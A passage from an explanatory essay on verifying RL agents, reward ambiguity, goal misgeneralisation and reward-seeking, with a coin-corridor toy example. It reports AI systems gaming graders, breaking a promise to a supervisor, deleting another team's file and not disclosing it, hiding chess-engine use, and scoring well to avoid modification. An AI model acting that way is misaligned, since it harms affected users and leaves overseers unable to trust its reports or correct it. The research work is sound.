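4. The stated objective is what the designers wanted.

A verification theorem can prove claims 1 and 2 because both compare the policy's total reward with that of other policies. Its hypotheses and conclusion contain nothing about goals or wishes. Here, an agent has a goal if its choices depend on whether they produce a certain result, and it would choose differently if different actions produced that result.

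### A corridor with a coin

An agent moves along a row of five cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it moves left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. A state consists of the agent's position and the coin's position, so there are 20 states in which the two are in different cells. During training the coin is always in cell 5, so only four of these states occur.

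If the coin is d cells away, the best attainable value is 0.9^(d−1), and moving closer is the only optimal action. In the four training states this means moving right, so any rule that moves right in those states is optimal in training, whatever it does in the other 16. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules, including "go to the coin" and "go right", but only "go to the coin" is optimal in all 20 states.

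Suppose instead that the coin is in cell 1 and the agent starts in cell 3. The rule "go to the coin" earns 0.9. The rule "go right" takes the agent to cell 5, where it pushes against the wall forever and earns nothing. The shortfall of "go right" is 0.171 at the first step, 0.154 at the second and 0.073 at every later step, and the discounted total is 0.9, as the gap identity requires. A check of all 20 states would therefore reject "go right".

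Passing that check would still not reveal the agent's goal. An agent trying to make the scoring program record a point would also walk to the coin in all 20 states. It would behave differently only if the program broke or the agent could edit it, and the model of the corridor contains no such states.

### Many rewards, one policy

The same ambiguity exists in every decision problem. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number c and adding a constant k changes each policy's objective from J to cJ + k/(1−γ), which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This holds only if the constant is still added after the episode ends. If the agent in the corridor received an extra 1 per step only until it took the coin, taking an adjacent coin would earn 2 in total, while avoiding it forever would earn 10.

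Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a larger family in 1999, called potential-based shaping. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state and add γΦ(y) − Φ(x) to the reward for moving from x to y. Over N steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

Σ γⁿ[ γΦ(Xₙ₊₁) − Φ(Xₙ) ] = γᴺΦ(X_N) − Φ(X₀).

The first term on the right tends to zero, so every policy's objective changes by the same amount, −Φ(X₀). In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the coin. At distance 3, a step towards the coin then earns an extra 1.2 and a step away loses 0.6. The agent now receives rewards for approaching the coin as well as for reaching it, but the optimal policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the optimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and original reward.

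If we know the transition probabilities, we can write down every reward for which a given policy π is optimal. Choose any bounded function w and any non-negative function δ(x,a) that is zero for the actions π takes, and set

r(x,a) = w(x) − γ Σ P(y|x,a) w(y) − δ(x,a).

Then w solves the Bellman equation and π always takes a maximising action, so π is optimal. Conversely, if π is optimal from every state for some reward r, then r has this form, with w = V* and δ the shortfall. In the corridor, a reward function has 40 numbers, one for each state-action pair. We can choose the 20 values of w freely, and the 20 shortfalls for the actions π does not take can be any non-negative numbers. The optimal policy therefore determines none of the 40 rewards. If w and δ are both zero, every reward is zero and every policy is optimal.

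In continuous time, Itô's formula produces the same effect. The earlier worked example had dX = a dt + dW, a penalty of a² for effort and a final penalty of X(1)². Replacing both penalties with a running reward of −a² − 2aX raises every admissible policy's objective by exactly 2. The new reward has no term for the final position, but its optimal policy still steers the state towards zero.

### Goal misgeneralisation

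Potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. Other pairs of rewards may have the same optimal policy in one environment but different ones in another. For example, rewarding an agent for reaching the right end and rewarding it for reaching the coin lead to the same behaviour only while the coin is at the right end.

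Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game much like the corridor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the coin was always at the right end of the level in training, and that the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in new levels, but its skills no longer serve the objective. The paper compares it to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

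Later work has studied which of the possible goals an agent learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 100 training pipelines in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and tested the agents in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features drive generalisation. Under the training reward, 65,536 rules are equally good, so other influences must determine which one the agent learns.

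The usual remedy is more varied training. In the corridor, each additional state that occurs in training halves the number of rules that remain optimal. But more variety may fail for an agent whose goal is a high score, because that agent would also go to the coin wherever it is, as long as the score counts coins.

### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

One position is that training tends to select for agents that seek reward. A habit such as running right works in one type of task, but working out what the grader (the process that scores an agent's output) rewards and then doing it works in nearly all of them. Suppose an agent reasons about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts at every type of task, and in each type uses a habit specific to that type in a fraction q. If both approaches succeed equally often, then across n types, training reinforces reasoning about the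 grader in proportion to np, but each habit only in proportion to q. With more than a thousand types, reasoning about the grader can start out a thousand times rarer than each habit and still be reinforced more.

The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In the model, sufficiently diverse training makes reasoning about reward dominant, however rare it is at first. The boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, and the condition np = q also gives such a line.

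Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines and models. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and these measurements offer a way to compare and test them.

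The formula for the optimal language model policy in the previous section, π* proportional to ref(y)·exp(r(y)/b), illustrates both the selection pressure and its limits. Let p now be the share of answers that have some trait. As the penalty weakens and 1/b rises, this share changes at the rate

p(1−p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

A trait spreads if the answers that have it score higher. But if two motivations lead to answers that score equally well, reward alone cannot change their relative frequency.

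This supports an objection in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of about equally plausible motivations. For example, an agent might seek high scores only to stop developers from modifying it. It would behave like a reward-seeker in training but have no reason to seek high scores from a grader that could no longer affect it.

Alexander Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward shapes behaviour without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to update the network's weights, but the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it. In the corridor, training can strengthen the connection that leads to "right" until the agent always moves right, without the network computing anything about coins or scores. Proving that a policy maximises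 reward therefore doesn't prove that the agent has reward as its goal.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward function evaluates. If an agent never reasons about its grader, training cannot reinforce that reasoning.

Turner's argument shows that training does not automatically produce reward-seeking. Reward-seeking could still be likely in a language model that has read about reinforcement learning and can reason about how graders work, and p is not zero for such a model.

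Others hold that we should attribute goals from behaviour, so that an agent has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict the agent's choices, whatever mechanism produces them. An advantage is that anyone can test such a claim without understanding the network's internal workings. Goal-directedness can be measured in bits, as the improvement in prediction over random guessing.

Suppose an agent in the corridor always goes to the coin. In the four training states, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the right end" both predict every move, so each gains 4 bits over random guessing. Over all 20 states, the first hypothesis gains 20 bits, while the second gains nothing because it is correct in only ten. A reward of zero everywhere also gains nothing because it makes no predictions, so the measure excludes this trivial explanation.

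The obvious reply is that the answer depends on which situations one tests, and "it wants the scoring program to record a point" also gains 20 bits. Behaviour can also change during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues note in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goal may shift so gradually that its behaviour changes only subtly. A defender of the behavioural view can answer by adding tests in which what the grader rewards differs from what the designers want. Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to include such cases.

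### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition is consistent with Turner's point, because a model with good habits but no representation of its grader does not count as reward-seeking, however high its reward.

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The experiment separates them by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers train two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy imply that the grader prefers some feature of the output, for instance list comprehensions in Python code (a compact way to build a list), while users prefer explicit loops.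 Those for the other copy reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Both copies must learn about two parties with opposite preferences. If the documents described only the grader's preference, the model might infer that users shared it and change its code to serve the users.

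The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tests the method on three models that the team had each trained to please a known party (the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method identified the correct party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the other two models, but the model trained to please users sided slightly more with the grader.

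The team then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. The model's preference for the grader increased during training, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of coding style. Its preferences changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

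Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents implied either that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
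|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second set of beliefs, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. An ordinary honesty test in which the grader visibly rewarded honesty might therefore have shown an improvement.

The average grader gap for list comprehensions was larger in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks than in the original models. It rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5.

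These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that it usually does. The increase during training was observed in only one run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The method also assumes that training on the documents changes only the intended beliefs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Either Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking or the test failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous, because they had needed many revisions of the documents and training procedure to get reliable measurements.

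### Scoring higher by doing what nobody wanted

A mistake in the stated objective can cause harm whatever goal the agent has. NIST, the US standards institute, describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

The safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache, where programmers keep files that speed up their work. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

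Suppose the stated objective is the number of megabytes freed, and unused files take up 4,000 MB. An agent that deletes only those files scores 4,000, while one that also deletes the other team's file scores 13,100. If there is nothing else to delete, a verification theorem would correctly certify the second policy as optimal, even though it is worse for the other team, and would give the first an optimality gap of 9,100.

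In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating is therefore not an inevitable result of current training methods.

A low rate of cheating in one set of scenarios might not carry over to others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple changes to make the test environments more secure reduced the overall cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

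Other agents can also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that cheating spreads by example. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Testing one agent at a time would miss this effect.

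It's also sometimes unclear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), the prompt told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, the model didn't use the engine in any of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the behaviour had stopped completely, but the change is too large to be chance. At least part of the problem was that the original prompt didn't clearly state what the tester wanted.

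Cheating also does not, by itself, reveal an agent's goal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult software tests, without reasoning about its grader. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misbehaviour of current models is still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly resembles an effort to perform well in training and evaluation.

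### Testing an agent against a human's values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask how few questions are enough to verify that an agent's behaviour agrees with a human's values. In the simplest setting, the human can write down a reward function, and the agent acts optimally for some reward function of its own. The agent counts as aligned if its policy is optimal for the human's reward function, or approximately aligned if the policy's optimality gap under that function is small enough.

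The corridor illustrates how a few questions can replace many. Change the rules so that reaching the right end also ends the episode, and let the agent start in any of cells 1 to 4. The human cares only about the coin. Suppose we know that the agent acts optimally for a reward of u for the coin and v for the right end, but we do not know u and v. If the coin is in cell 5, the agent receives both. There are 16 possible starting states, but leaving ties aside, two questions are enough:

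1. With the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 1, does it go left? The coin is three steps away and the right end is one step away, so an agent that values the coin goes left only if 0.81u > v.
2. With the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 5, does it go right? It does so only if u + v > 0.

An agent that passes both must have a positive u, with v between −u and 0.81u. Going to the coin is then its best choice in all 16 states. The first question covers every case with the coin on the left because the incentive to go right is strongest there.

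This conclusion relies on assuming that the agent is rational and that its reward has the given form. Without those assumptions, the two questions test only two states, and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rules would pass. One of them goes left only when the coin is in cell 1, so it fails if the coin is in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 4.

Even a rational agent can pass without having the human's goal. An agent with u = 1 and v = 0.5 behaves perfectly in this corridor, although it also values the right end. In a longer corridor, with the coin eight steps to the left and the right end one step away, it would go right, because the coin would be worth only 0.48 to it.

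Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a test with a constant number of queries can verify exact or approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. The tester needs truthful answers about something that reveals the agent's reward, such as its numerical weights, its estimates of value or its preferences between outcomes, because a record of past behaviour is not enough. For humans who cannot write down their values, Brown and colleagues propose approximate tests and rules of thumb, which they try out in gridworlds and a simulated driving task.

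A language model does not come with a list of reward weights, and it may not be rational in the required sense. It may also recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's and users' conflicting preferences directly in a prompt, one model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It gave the answer an aligned model would give, but its reasoning was that of a reward-seeker.
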